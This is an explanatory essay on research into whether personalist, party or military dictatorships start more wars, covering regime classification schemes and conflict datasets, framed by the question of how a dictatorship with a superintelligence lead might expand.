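# Which Kinds of Dictatorship Start Wars, and What a Dictatorship with Superintelligence Would Do

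## The question and the ideas it rests on

Political scientists who study war have long disagreed about how much a country's form of government matters. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a state whose citizens had to consent to war would hesitate to start one, because the citizens would bear its burdens. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the balance of power, reply that governments of every kind behave much alike abroad. Both camps mostly compared democracies with all other states. Researchers have systematically compared dictatorships with one another only since about 2000. A dictatorship, or autocracy, is a state whose people do not choose their rulers in free and fair elections. The best-known claim from this research is that dictatorships in which one leader rules unchecked start more military conflicts than those in which a party leadership can remove the leader.

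In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks argues that the difference arises partly because nobody inside the first kind of regime can restrain or remove an overly belligerent leader. Iraq and China illustrate the contrast. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979 and invaded Iran the next year. The war went on for eight years and gained him nothing lasting. Two years after the ceasefire he invaded Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove his army out early in 1991. He stayed in power for another twelve years. China has been more cautious since Mao Zedong died in 1976. It invaded Vietnam in February 1979, withdrew about a month later, and fought Vietnamese forces over a reef in the South China Sea in 1988. But in the four decades after the 1979 invasion it fought no other war on that scale, while its economy and armed forces grew enormously.

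Both countries were dictatorships with a ruling party and a large army, so neither feature explains the difference. But comparing two countries can't settle much. Iraq, unlike China, had a small, rich and badly defended neighbour, and perhaps a more cautious Iraqi ruler would also have wanted Kuwait. Researchers have therefore turned to statistics covering many states over many decades.

The claim has a new use because a dictatorship might one day hold a large lead in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, strategy and weapons design. If the lead were so large that no coalition of other states could resist, would the dictatorship use it to expand, and would it matter whether one man or a party leadership ruled? No state has been in that position, so any answer has to start from how dictatorships have behaved when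 other states could fight back.

### Kinds of dictatorship

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, sort the dictatorships of 1946 to 2010 by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security apparatus. They look for the small group that makes the most important decisions. That group often differs from the one the constitution names, since many dictatorships keep up a façade of democratic institutions while informal rules determine who has a say. They use several categories, including monarchies, but the argument about war relies mostly on three of them.

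A personalist regime is a dictatorship whose leader, a civilian or a general, controls appointments and the security forces himself, so that no group inside the regime can check or remove him. He still needs supporters, but Geddes and colleagues point out that he often keeps his freedom of action by balancing rival groups of them against each other, and the army is just one of these groups. Saddam's Iraq and Stalin's Soviet Union were personalist regimes even though they had ruling parties, the Ba'ath Party and the Communist Party.

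In a party regime, the civilian leaders of the ruling party can constrain or remove the leader. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet party leadership forced him, Stalin's eventual successor, to retire. Nobody could do that to Stalin, although he led the same party and state. A country is therefore a party regime only if the people at the top of its ruling party can act against the leader, and that can change without a revolution.

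A military regime, or junta, is a dictatorship in which a group of officers rules and can constrain or remove the leader. Argentina in 1982 is the usual example. General Leopoldo Galtieri's government seized the Falkland Islands and lost them to Britain ten weeks later, and his fellow officers forced him out within days of the surrender. A general whose fellow officers can no longer constrain or remove him runs a personalist regime. To tell the two apart, Geddes and colleagues look at, among other things, who controls the security apparatus and whether the dictator has had other officers killed or jailed.

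Weeks's names for these types are common in the literature. She calls a dictatorship with a constrained civilian leadership a machine and one with a constrained military leadership a junta. An unconstrained civilian ruler is a boss, and an unconstrained military ruler is a strongman. Bosses and strongmen make up the personalist regimes. Unlike personalist regimes, machines and juntas have a domestic audience, meaning people who can punish a leader for a foreign policy decision. This audience consists of voters in a democracy, senior party figures in a machine, and other officers in a junta.

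Such labels have practical consequences. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) reviewed *Dictators at War and Peace*, the 2014 book in which Weeks expanded her argument. Dan Reiter observed in his introduction that she generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, and that on her theory China should therefore be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Two years after he wrote this in January 2016, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, under Xi Jinping, so anyone applying the theory to China today has to decide whether the label still fits.

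### What it means to start a conflict

Statistical work on which states start wars mostly counts militarized disputes, a much broader category than invasions. In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The act must explicitly target the other state's government, representatives, forces, property or territory. The standard list is the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. Disputes range from verbal threats to combat. The definition stops short of war, but some disputes become wars, and the project's coders mark those.

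Many disputes in the data are small. In February 1994 Hungary put its border guards on alert because it feared a reprisal from neighbouring Yugoslavia, which was expecting Western air strikes. Yugoslavia did nothing to Hungary, but the episode still went into the data as a dispute that ended in stalemate. The same data include Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A finding that one sort of regime starts more disputes therefore doesn't show that it starts more wars.

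Researchers usually count the state that took the first militarized action as the one that started a dispute, whether or not it was to blame. A government can therefore count as having started a dispute even if it moved troops to the border because it had good reason to expect an attack.

A dispute also need not become a war. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, pointed out that one state can start a dispute, but a war takes two. The target can give in, as Austria did in March 1938 and the Czech lands did a year later, when Germany took them over without a war because they judged resistance hopeless. The question about superintelligence is therefore best put in terms of expansion, which means gaining control over territory or over other governments, either by war or by threats that make war unnecessary. A state that nobody could resist might expand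 a great deal while fighting very little, so counting its wars would make it look peaceful.

### What the democratic peace claims

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. Democracies have fought dictatorships, as when Britain fought Argentina in 1982 and the United States led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. These wars do not count against the democratic peace, because it is a claim about pairs of democracies, not about how peaceful democracies are in general.

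People often conflate the claim that democracies do not fight each other with the claim that dictatorships are belligerent. Reiter recalls that Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used both to justify spreading democracy. The first claim is about how two democracies treat each other and the second is about how a dictatorship treats all other states, so evidence for the first does not establish the second. Weeks addresses the second by asking how often a given type of regime starts conflicts with states of any kind. Her work challenges the blanket claim about dictatorships, but not the claim that democracies are at peace with each other.

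The two literatures help each other. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, reason that we should have more confidence in an explanation of the democratic peace if it also accounts for similar behaviour among particular kinds of dictatorship. If democracies avoid fighting each other because their leaders fear losing office over a failed war, a party leader who fears his own colleagues should show some of the same restraint. If democracies avoid fighting each other because they share liberal values and therefore trust each other, we have no reason to expect that restraint from a party dictatorship.

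The distinction also limits what anyone can conclude about superintelligence. A democracy with an overwhelming lead in superintelligence would still face many dictatorships, and the democratic peace does not cover how it would treat them. The finding also does not apply to a dictatorship with such a lead.

### Why the evidence comes from a world with resistance

External balancing is resistance to a powerful state by other states that ally or arm against it. European powers formed one coalition after another against Napoleon until they beat him. In 1990 Saddam's army overran Kuwait in about two days, and within six months more than thirty states had joined a coalition that went to war to drive it out. Saddam probably did not expect this. Other rulers did expect such a response and did not attack, but those decisions appear in a list of conflicts only as years without one.

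Balancing was imperfect, and no one came to Hungary's aid when Soviet troops crushed its uprising in 1956. But the Soviet leaders who gave the order still had to consider American nuclear weapons and what NATO would do if they went further west. The dispute data begin in 1816, and Geddes and colleagues' data on dictatorships begin in 1946. No dictatorship in either period was too powerful for all the other states together to stop. The United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 probably came nearest to having no serious opposition, but it was a democracy, and Russia's nuclear arsenal was still pointed at it.

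This matters because leaders can hold back from war for different reasons. In the book, Weeks breaks a decision for war into four parts: the benefits of winning compared with carrying on without force, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat, and the likelihood of winning. If one side has an overwhelming advantage, its costs of fighting are small and its victory is close to certain, so the decision depends only on the benefits of winning. Party leaderships that have been careful because they feared losing would then lose most of their reason for care, while those that saw little to gain from ruling other countries might well stay careful.

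The same reasoning applies differently to personalist rulers. Weeks argues, in part, that the men who rise to the top of personalist regimes tend to have traits that make them readier to use force, and winning more easily would not change those traits. So the gap between the two kinds of dictatorship could narrow, as party regimes lose their fear of defeat, or stay wide. We can't tell which from the raw difference in conflict rates.

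Superintelligence might remove the expectation of resistance. States that are each too weak to stop an aggressor can balance against him by pooling their soldiers, factories and scientists until the total is larger than his. But a state that led in superintelligence could run vast numbers of copies of an AI that designs weapons, plans operations and breaks into computer networks better than the combined experts of every rival. Another ally would then add very little to the coalition. The leading state might also be able to act before a coalition was ready. The coalition against Iraq in 1990 needed more than five months to assemble before it attacked, and a state that could see an alliance forming and act in days would not have to wait for it.

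Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the argument, because a weak state with a few dozen survivable warheads can deter a much stronger one. The leading state would have to be confident enough to risk its own cities that it could find and disable those warheads or stop them in flight. Rivals might also steal the technology or catch up. Whether any one state could gain and keep such a lead is seriously disputed, and the question about dictatorships applies only if one does.

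### How to get from the record to an answer

Researchers have to classify regimes before they look at who fought whom, because early mistakes carry through to the later steps. If they label a ruler unchecked because he launched a reckless war, the claim that unchecked rulers start more wars becomes true by definition. Next they count conflicts, which requires deciding what qualifies as a dispute and who moved first. Then they compare regime types, adjusting for the fact that a large state with many neighbours has more chances to fight than an island.

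A measured difference between kinds of dictatorship may not be caused by regime type. Dangerous regions might produce both strongmen and wars, in which case replacing a strongman with a party leadership would change little. The next step is to test whether regime type is the cause. The step after that is to compare dictatorships with democracies, pair by pair, to see whether the difference between democracy and dictatorship matters more or less than the differences among dictatorships.

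For superintelligence, the reason some kinds of dictatorship start more wars than others matters more than the size of the difference, because we need to know the reason to judge whether the pattern would outlast the conditions that produced it. Any proposed reason has to fit what rulers and their advisers said and did when they chose war. The last step is to apply whatever has held up to a world where states no longer balance against a stronger power, and there we have no data to check the answer.

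## Classifying a dictatorship

Political scientists have several schemes for classifying dictatorships, some of which they designed to study questions other than war. Two schemes often put the same country in different groups, so the choice of scheme affects what a comparison of conflict records can show.

### Party, army or one man

Barbara Geddes proposed the best-known scheme in 1999 to explain why some dictatorships last longer than others. She used only the party, military and personalist types, and left out monarchies, rarer kinds of autocracy, periods of dictatorship shorter than three years, and countries that became independent at the end of the Cold War.

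Geddes and colleagues filled those gaps in 2014. Their data cover 280 regimes in countries with more than a million people, and 4,587 country-years (one country in one year). They added monarchies, oligarchies and indirect military rule. In oligarchies such as South Africa before 1994, competitive elections chose the leaders but most people could not vote. Under indirect military rule, elected politicians hold office while the army bans popular parties or controls the most important policies. Countries that mix party, military and personal rule get hybrid labels, such as "Military-Personal" and "Party-Military" in the version of the data redistributed by QoG, a research institute in Gothenburg. Hybrid labels describe mixed cases better than a forced choice would, but anyone comparing party regimes with personalist ones has to decide where the hybrids go.

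The main advantage of this scheme is that it is about power inside the ruling group, as is the argument about war. Measures of how democratic a country is don't capture this. On Polity, a widely used scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), Geddes and colleagues find that monarchies typically score lowest, followed by party regimes, while personalist and military regimes usually score somewhat higher. A researcher who used low Polity scores to find unchecked rulers would therefore pick out many of the wrong countries.

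The main drawback is that the label applies to a regime, which can outlast several rulers. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by its ruling group, so they count one Iranian regime from 1925 to 1979, under two shahs, and another since then. Fewer than half of the leadership changes in dictatorships after the Second World War ended the regime, so one label often covers rulers with very different amounts of power. They also count a regime as a party regime even if the ruling party can constrain the dictator only "at times", so a party regime can include long periods when the party can't.

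### Judging by the leader's uniform

José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland use a much simpler rule. They class a dictatorship as military if its leader wears or has ever worn a uniform, and otherwise as a monarchy or a civilian dictatorship. Their rule puts Galtieri, whose fellow officers threw him out, in the same group as Idi Amin, the general who ruled Uganda from 1971 to 1979 and had many of his own officers killed. Geddes and colleagues class rulers like Amin as personalist.

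The simple rule has an advantage for the study of war because anyone can check whether a man was an officer, and knowing that he later launched a disastrous war can't change the answer. Geddes and colleagues agree that simple rules are better if all else is equal, but they reject this one because it ignores how power works among the officers. They try to limit judgement by asking their coders only for facts and doing the interpretation themselves. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but they still depend on judgement.

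These choices also affect research on war. Kim (2016), in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?*, points out that the three leading studies of military dictatorships and conflict use three datasets that define a military regime differently. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans used the uniform rule. Brian Lai and Dan Slater built their types from Polity and a general archive of country statistics. Weeks used Geddes's data. Lai and Slater use the same four names for their types as Weeks, so the two studies may count different countries as "juntas."

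### Weeks's two scales

Weeks built two scales from the answers about each regime that underlie Geddes's labels, instead of simply adopting the labels. Eight yes-or-no questions measure the leader's personal power, including whether he personally controls the security forces, whether he chooses most members of the politburo (a ruling party's top committee) or its equivalent, and whether specialists regard that body as a rubber stamp. Five more questions measure military rule, including whether the leader is or was a high-ranking officer and whether officers hold cabinet posts unrelated to defence.

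A regime's score on each scale is the share of answers that point towards personal or military rule, and Weeks sets the cutoff at 0.5 on both. Suppose six of the eight answers on personal power point to an unchecked leader and two of the five on military rule point to the army. The regime scores 0.75 and 0.4, so it is a boss regime. For 1946 to 1999 her 2012 article has the following numbers of country-years:

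| | Leader constrained | Leader unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | Machine: 717 | Boss: 691 |
| Military | Junta: 410 | Strongman: 637 |

Weeks uses one scale for whether a leader's colleagues can stop him and another for whether they are soldiers. Geddes's original scheme doesn't separate these questions, because its personalist group contains both civilians and generals.

The cutoff loses information, however. A regime with three signs of personal power counts as constrained, like a regime with none, while a regime with five falls in the other group, even though three is closer to five than to none. One or two disputed answers can therefore move a country near the cutoff from one type to another. The questions also count equally, and it's not obvious that they should. Control of the secret police is probably better evidence of whether colleagues can remove a leader than any of the other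 signs.

### Scoring rulers year by year

Later researchers have dealt with both problems by giving each ruler a score for each year. Joseph Wright, one of Geddes's co-authors, built such an index from yearly answers to questions much like Weeks's, for example whether the dictator controls military promotions or has created an armed force loyal to himself. He treats personalism as a quantity that nobody can observe directly and each answer as imperfect evidence of it. In the standard form of this kind of model, the probability that a regime shows a particular sign is

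P(sign) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the regime's unobserved level of personalism in that year, b is the level at which the sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and a is how sharply the sign separates regimes above that level from those below it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers together. Signs that distinguish well between regimes get more weight than signs that appear in almost all of them. Each score has a margin of error.

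The political scientist Xavier Marquez, in *An index of personal power*, combines the three kinds of measure available: legal or practical constraints on the executive, how much of a regime's life a single leader has been in power, and specialists' overall judgements of whether a regime is personal. Elected leaders can also gather personal power, so *Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) provides a yearly index for democracies from 1991 to 2020.

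V-Dem, a large project that asks country specialists to rate political institutions, provides yearly measures of constraints on the executive. Its measure of legislative constraints is a poor guide to party dictatorships, where the body that can stop the leader is usually a party committee, not the parliament. The Soviet parliament restrained neither Stalin nor Khrushchev, but Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership were able to remove him. A measure of parliamentary power would probably show little difference between the two leaders.

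Yearly scores of personalism are useful for studying how a dictatorship changes, but they make it harder to sort dictatorships into kinds. If personalism is a matter of degree, the claim about war becomes that the risk rises with the leader's power. Researchers still have to find out whether the risk rises steadily or jumps once nobody can remove him.

### The Soviet Union, China and Russia

The Soviet Union shows that classifying regimes can give a different result from classifying individual rulers. Stalin's rule had nearly every sign of personal rule. His secret police shot or imprisoned most of the Central Committee that the party had elected in 1934, along with much of the army's high command, and he decided who sat in the Politburo. After he died in March 1953, his successors began to limit one another's power. In June they arrested Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, and by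 the end of the year they had shot him. In 1957 a majority of the party's top committee tried to depose Khrushchev, who survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. His colleagues removed him in 1964.

Geddes and colleagues classify the Soviet Union under both Stalin and Khrushchev as a party regime because the same party supplied the leaders throughout. Weeks codes Stalin's rule as a boss regime and Khrushchev's as a machine. The Berlin blockade of 1948 is therefore attributed to a party regime in the first coding and to a boss in the second. Weeks's coding is clearly better here for testing whether leaders behave differently when colleagues can remove them, because the single label combines the two kinds of regime being compared.

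China raises the same problem. Geddes and colleagues treat it as a party regime from 1949 on, but Mao's power varied a good deal during that time. In 1962, after the famine of 1959 to 1961, the party could partly restrain him. His colleagues, led by the head of state Liu Shaoqi, took over much of economic policy and reversed some of his policies. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against them. By 1967 the party could not protect Liu, its second most senior figure, and he died in detention in 1969.

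Weeks classifies China after 1976 as a machine, and that label fits the following decades better, though not perfectly. Deng Xiaoping dominated Chinese politics in the 1980s without ever being president or head of the party, and the two men who headed the party under him both lost their posts when he turned against them. But he had to bargain with other veterans of the revolution, and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each gave up the party leadership while still alive.

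Scholars disagree about how to classify China under Xi Jinping. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) notes that the regime-type data end in 2010. Xi took over the party in 2012, so anyone who classifies his rule has to extend the scheme. Dan Reiter still used Weeks's machine label in 2016, but Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* reports that researchers now place China among the personalist dictatorships, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea, Venezuela and Nicaragua, though it is formally still a party dictatorship.

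Some of the usual evidence for the change is weak. The Science Norway article mentions that Xi is president, head of the party and head of the military, but Jiang and Hu also held all three posts. Other evidence is stronger. Xi ended the presidential term limit, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the top committee with close allies. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. China today would probably score near or above the cutoff on Weeks's eight questions. Xi seems to control the security forces and the choice of the Politburo, but he has not arranged for a relative to succeed him, and specialists know too little about the Politburo's workings to say whether it ever overrules him.

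This is hard to settle from outside, because outsiders can't see whether anyone has the power to remove a leader until somebody uses it. Few foreigners expected Khrushchev's fall, for example. The safest description of China in 2026 is a party regime that has moved a long way towards personal rule, though exactly how far is unclear.

Specialists disagree less about Russia. Geddes and colleagues class it as personalist, and both Reiter in 2016 and the researchers in the Science Norway article describe Vladimir Putin as a leader without effective checks. The party that supports him, United Russia, has never chosen or removed a national leader. In 2008 he obeyed the constitution and left the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, but he remained the most powerful man in the country as prime minister and became president again four years later. In 2016 he created a National Guard that answers directly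 to him and put his former bodyguard in charge. In January 2020 the whole government resigned on the day he announced changes to the constitution, which allow him to stay in office until 2036.

It is harder to say when Russia reached this point. A single label for the whole period treats Putin in 2001, when regional governors, rich businessmen and television stations still had power of their own, the same as Putin in 2021. Yearly measures can show such a change, and Marquez, using Russia as his example, judges them generally reasonable in *An index of personal power*. Weeks's data end in 1999, so her results don't directly cover Putin.

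This kind of problem now arises in more countries. According to CNAS, personalist regimes made up 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 and 40 per cent in 2010, and their share appears to have kept growing. Many of these regimes became personalist gradually, so a type assigned only at the beginning will miss the change.

### Dictatorships that fit none of the types

Weeks's four types cover only about 41 per cent of the country-years of dictatorship in her book, which spans 1945 to 2000. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Alex Weisiger breaks down the book's country-years into 627 for machines, 294 for juntas, 548 for bosses and 584 for strongmen, which are lower counts than in her article. Another 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes and 1,446 to other stable authoritarian governments.

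Most of the other stable governments are monarchies, in the Persian Gulf and elsewhere. The group also includes Iran after 1979 and, oddly, France in the 1960s. Weisiger argued that several of these governments could plausibly count as machines. Clerics in Iran can hold leaders to account, and a king's relatives can threaten him, as when Qatar's crown prince deposed his father in 1995. These countries fall outside the four types because Geddes left them out of her original data, and Weeks's theory does not require excluding them.

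Weeks agreed that someone should check whether including them changes her results, and the 2014 data make that possible. The effect could go either way. Kim includes monarchies and finds them the most peaceful dictatorships, so counting them as machines would probably make machines look even more cautious. Iran, which has had many armed confrontations since 1979, would make machines look less cautious. Whoever sorts these cases should do it before looking at the conflict records.

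### Civilians who answer to an army

Alexander Downes, another reviewer in the roundtable, raised the more basic objection that Weeks assumes the civilians who run a machine control their army. If they don't, a civilian leader may have more to fear from his generals than from his party colleagues, and the generals may punish him for refusing to fight.

His main example is Imperial Japan. Under the constitution of 1889 the army or the navy could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one, and they did so several times. In 1931 Japan's army in Manchuria provoked a war there against the prime minister's orders, and the government could not stop its advance. Weeks codes Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta by 1937. Downes saw no reason for the change in coding, since the prime minister in 1937 was a civilian, there had been no successful coup, and the constitution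 was the same.

Weeks replied that her types depend on who can punish the leader, so a civilian prime minister can head a junta. By 1937, she argued, Japan's civilian leaders knew they needed the military's support to survive. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932, and rebel soldiers had killed several senior politicians in 1936. Her reply answers the objection for 1937 but not for 1931, when the army could already topple governments and start wars on its own. Weeks accepted that Japan's constitution shows how hard it is to sort regimes into four types.

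Downes's account of Germany before the First World War is similar. The Kaiser had authority over the armed forces and foreign policy, and civilian ministers had almost no part in military planning. The ministers hoped to keep Britain out of a European war, but the army's plan required invading Belgium, which was very likely to bring Britain in. Weeks thought Germany, too, might count as a junta under her definition.

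Egypt in 1967 is a different case, because Weeks codes its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as an unchecked strongman. Downes drew on research by Risa Brooks, who describes Nasser as struggling for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer controlled the intelligence agencies, blocked Nasser's attempts to take over officer appointments, and sent troops into Sinai without consulting Nasser. Israel then attacked and defeated Egypt in six days. If Brooks is right, Weeks's data attribute the conflict to an unchecked ruler, although it arose partly because Nasser could not control his own army. Weeks called the case difficult and left it to specialists on Egypt.

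Nobody knows how many dictatorships are like this. Downes noted that soldiers carried out 260 of the 501 irregular removals of leaders for which the manner of removal is known. Juntas make up only about 14 per cent of the country-years in Weeks's four types, so Downes inferred that armies often threaten civilian rulers too. The evidence is only suggestive, because strongmen also fall to coups and the count includes elected leaders. But it makes the machine label doubtful wherever civilian control of the army is weak. For those countries, a coder needs to ask why the people who can remove a leader would do so, and neither of Weeks's scales measures that.

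## Counting who starts conflicts

Even if everyone agreed on which rulers were unchecked, researchers would still have to choose which events to count. This is difficult because the most important events are rare and the common ones are often trivial.

Most studies count militarized disputes, which the Correlates of War Project records. The project also keeps a separate list of wars. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project lists crises, and the political scientist Dan Altman has compiled a list of attempts to seize territory.

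| Event | What qualifies | Cases | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarized dispute | One state threatens, displays or uses force against another | Over 2,400 | 1816–2014 |
| Dispute involving force | A blockade, seizure, occupation, attack, clash or war | About two-thirds of disputes | 1816–2014 |
| International crisis | Leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a raised risk of fighting | About 500 | Since 1918 |
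| Interstate war | Sustained combat between states' regular forces, with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 95 | 1816–2007 |
| Attempted conquest | A state uses its forces to try to take territory from another | 175 | 1918–2024 |

Counting only disputes that involved force is a poor way to remove the trivial ones. Under the coding rules, seizing a ship is a use of force, while a nuclear alert is only a display of force. Dropping threats and displays could therefore keep many quarrels over fishing boats and exclude a nuclear alert. Gibler and Miller (2023) warn users not to treat the scale as a ranking in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, which accompanies their corrected version of the dispute data.

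An ICB crisis is closer to what most people mean by a dangerous confrontation, because it depends on whether leaders thought fighting had become more likely. But coders can't easily find out what leaders thought in a closed dictatorship. Kim compared regimes using disputes, disputes involving force and ICB crises, and got broadly the same answer each time. This suggests that the choice among those three measures matters little to his comparison, though none of them counts wars or conquests.

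The list has only 95 wars in 192 years, about one every two years, and even these large events are hard to code. Dan Reiter, Allan Stam and Michael Horowitz rechecked the list in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, using the project's own criteria. They found that more than 30 per cent of the wars needed a correction to at least one basic fact: whether the war belonged on the list, who took part, who started it or how it ended.

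Altman's list comes closest to a direct count of attempts at expansion. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement of his book *Taking Territory*, reports that he found 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) showed that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common after 1945 than scholars had recognized. Governments now more often seize a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* reports that an earlier count of his found 84 such land grabs since 1916, only 28 of which met with immediate retaliation, so a list of wars leaves out most of them.

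### Errors and double counting

The dispute data contain many errors. In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little recommend removing 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total, because they do not meet the Correlates of War Project's own criteria. For 19 of these, they could find no source supporting the original entry.

Some entries count the same events twice. Gibler and Miller point to a dispute between Germany and Belgium that runs from November 1939 to the German invasion in May 1940, although the entry for the Second World War already covers both countries in those months. Glenn Palmer and colleagues, who maintain the official data, replied in 2020 that they accepted most of the proposed removals and mergers, but argued that the corrections rarely made much difference to published findings.

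A single long war can also produce dozens of entries. *MID Data*, a page on Douglas Gibler's website, lists 84 disputes that were attacks on shipping during the Tanker War between Iran and Iraq from 1984 to 1988. They make up almost 4 per cent of all disputes. A researcher who counts each one separately will exaggerate how often Iran and Saddam's Iraq decided to start a new conflict.

### Naming the aggressor

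The dispute data put the first state to act on Side A, and researchers usually count that state as the initiator. If nobody knows who acted first, Gibler and Miller call the event a clash and put the state with the lower country code on Side A. The codes are just identification numbers. Russia's is 365 and China's is 710, so Russia would be on Side A in any such clash between the two, and a careless user of the data would record Russia as the aggressor.

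In the list of wars, the initiator is instead the state whose forces made the first substantial attack, even if another state made the first threat.

The alternative is to identify the state that wanted to change the status quo, called the revisionist. The dispute data also include this coding. It reflects motives better, because a state may strike first to keep what it already has. But it requires more judgement, since the coder has to decide what each government wanted and when the status quo began.

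Who started the Six-Day War of 1967 depends on the rule used. That May, Egypt sent troops into Sinai and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. This was the first substantial attack, so under the rule for wars, Israel, a democracy, started it.

The rule for disputes gives the opposite answer. A table in *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a university course exercise, dates the dispute from 17 December 1966 and lists the outcome as a victory for Side B. Israel won, so it must be on Side B and its Arab opponents on Side A.

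A coder looking for the revisionist would probably also choose Egypt, because Israeli ships had been using the strait for ten years. But Nasser said that he was restoring the situation that existed before Israel's invasion of 1956, and a coder who accepted that starting point might not call Egypt revisionist. So one coder can count the war against a democracy and another can count it against a dictatorship that Weeks codes as an unchecked strongman, without either making a mistake.

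For a question about expansion, what a state wanted matters more than who fired first. But outsiders can check who fired first far more easily, and a researcher who already believes that strongmen are aggressive may be too quick to see them as revisionists. It makes sense to compare regimes by both measures and see whether the result holds.

### Thirty-eight wars

Counting only wars excludes trivial cases but leaves very few to compare. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* (Mukhametov, 2026) identifies the type of regime that started each of the 38 interstate wars on the Correlates of War list between 1946 and 2007. Mukhametov concludes that military rulers were not the most warlike dictators and that personalist dictatorships typically rank ahead of them.

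By his count, however, party regimes started more wars than personalist regimes. Using Geddes and colleagues' types, he attributes 29 per cent of the 38 wars (about 11) to party regimes, 18 per cent (about 7) to personalist regimes, 16 per cent (about 6) to military regimes and 5 per cent (about 2) to monarchies. Democracies started the other 32 per cent (about 12). Taken at face value, the tally contradicts the claim that unchecked rulers start more wars than party leaderships.

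This count is weak evidence either way, because a few classification decisions could change the order. North Vietnam started two of the wars that Mukhametov lists under party regimes, and both were offshoots of the Vietnam War. If two wars moved from the party column to the personalist one, the two types would tie at nine.

Chance could also produce a gap of this size. If each type started nine wars on average over such a period, and the wars were independent of one another, each type's count would fall between 4 and 15 about 95 per cent of the time. A result of 11 against 7 would therefore not be unusual.

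Mukhametov also concludes that generals who ruled alone started more wars than juntas did. But he finds only one war that a junta started, Argentina's over the Falklands. He notes that military rule usually lasts only three to five years at a time, so juntas may have started fewer wars simply because they were in power for less time.

The whole tally has this problem. To compare how dangerous different regimes are, we need to divide the number of wars each type started by the number of years that regimes of that type existed:

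rate = wars started / regime-years

A regime-year is one regime in power for one year. Mukhametov does not report regime-years, so the counts below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Type | Wars started (Mukhametov, approximate) | Regime-years (illustrative) | Wars per 100 regime-years (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 11 | 2,000 | 0.55 |
| Personalist | 7 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Military | 6 | 500 | 1.20 |

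With these numbers the order reverses, and military regimes go from last to first. Different invented numbers would give a different order, so the table is not evidence about real regimes, but it shows that we cannot tell from shares of wars which type was most likely to start one.

Even regime-years are a crude measure of opportunity, since they don't account for how many other states each country could have fought. Most statistical studies therefore count directed dyad-years, each of which is one state's opportunity to start a conflict with one other state in one year. Iraq's opportunity to attack Kuwait in 1990 is one, and Kuwait's opportunity to attack Iraq that year is another. A world of 190 states has 190 × 189 = 35,910 directed dyad-years every year, and nearly all pass without a dispute.

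Many of these opportunities are not realistic. Paraguay is unlikely ever to attack Mongolia, so researchers often keep only pairs of neighbours and pairs that include a great power, or adjust for distance. Otherwise, a type of regime that happened to be common in remote places would look more peaceful than it is.

Counting by pair and year also reduces double counting. Gibler and colleagues note that France and Italy had three separate disputes in 1860. A researcher who asks only whether France started a dispute with Italy that year counts at most one.

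### Disputes and the wish to conquer

Because wars are so rare, researchers usually study disputes instead, which are common enough for statistical work. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected that many disputes recorded in this kind of data were minor and that leaders never ordered some of them.

Downes and Sechser asked whether democracies make more believable threats than other states, and found that the datasets scholars had used to answer that question contained few threats of any kind. Their objection matters at least as much for research on dictatorships. Weeks's argument is about leaders who decide to use force and colleagues who might punish them for it. If a patrol strays over a border, or a naval captain boards a trawler on his own initiative, no leader has decided to use force, so the episode is not evidence about whether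 colleagues restrain leaders.

The effect of unauthorized incidents on the comparison between regimes depends on where they happen. Suppose personalist regimes deliberately start six disputes and party regimes start three, and each type also has four that no leader ordered. The recorded totals are ten and seven, so the data show a ratio of about 1.4 when the true ratio is 2. But unauthorized incidents may be more common where the army is badly disciplined or the coastline is in dispute. If both are true of personalist regimes more often, the data would show a difference that their leaders' decisions did not cause.

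Even a dispute that a leader ordered may have nothing to do with conquest. Britain and Iceland confronted each other at sea over fishing rights several times between 1958 and 1976, and neither wanted the other's land. A ruler who wants his neighbours' land may still start few disputes, because he expects to lose or because his neighbours give way before he sends troops.

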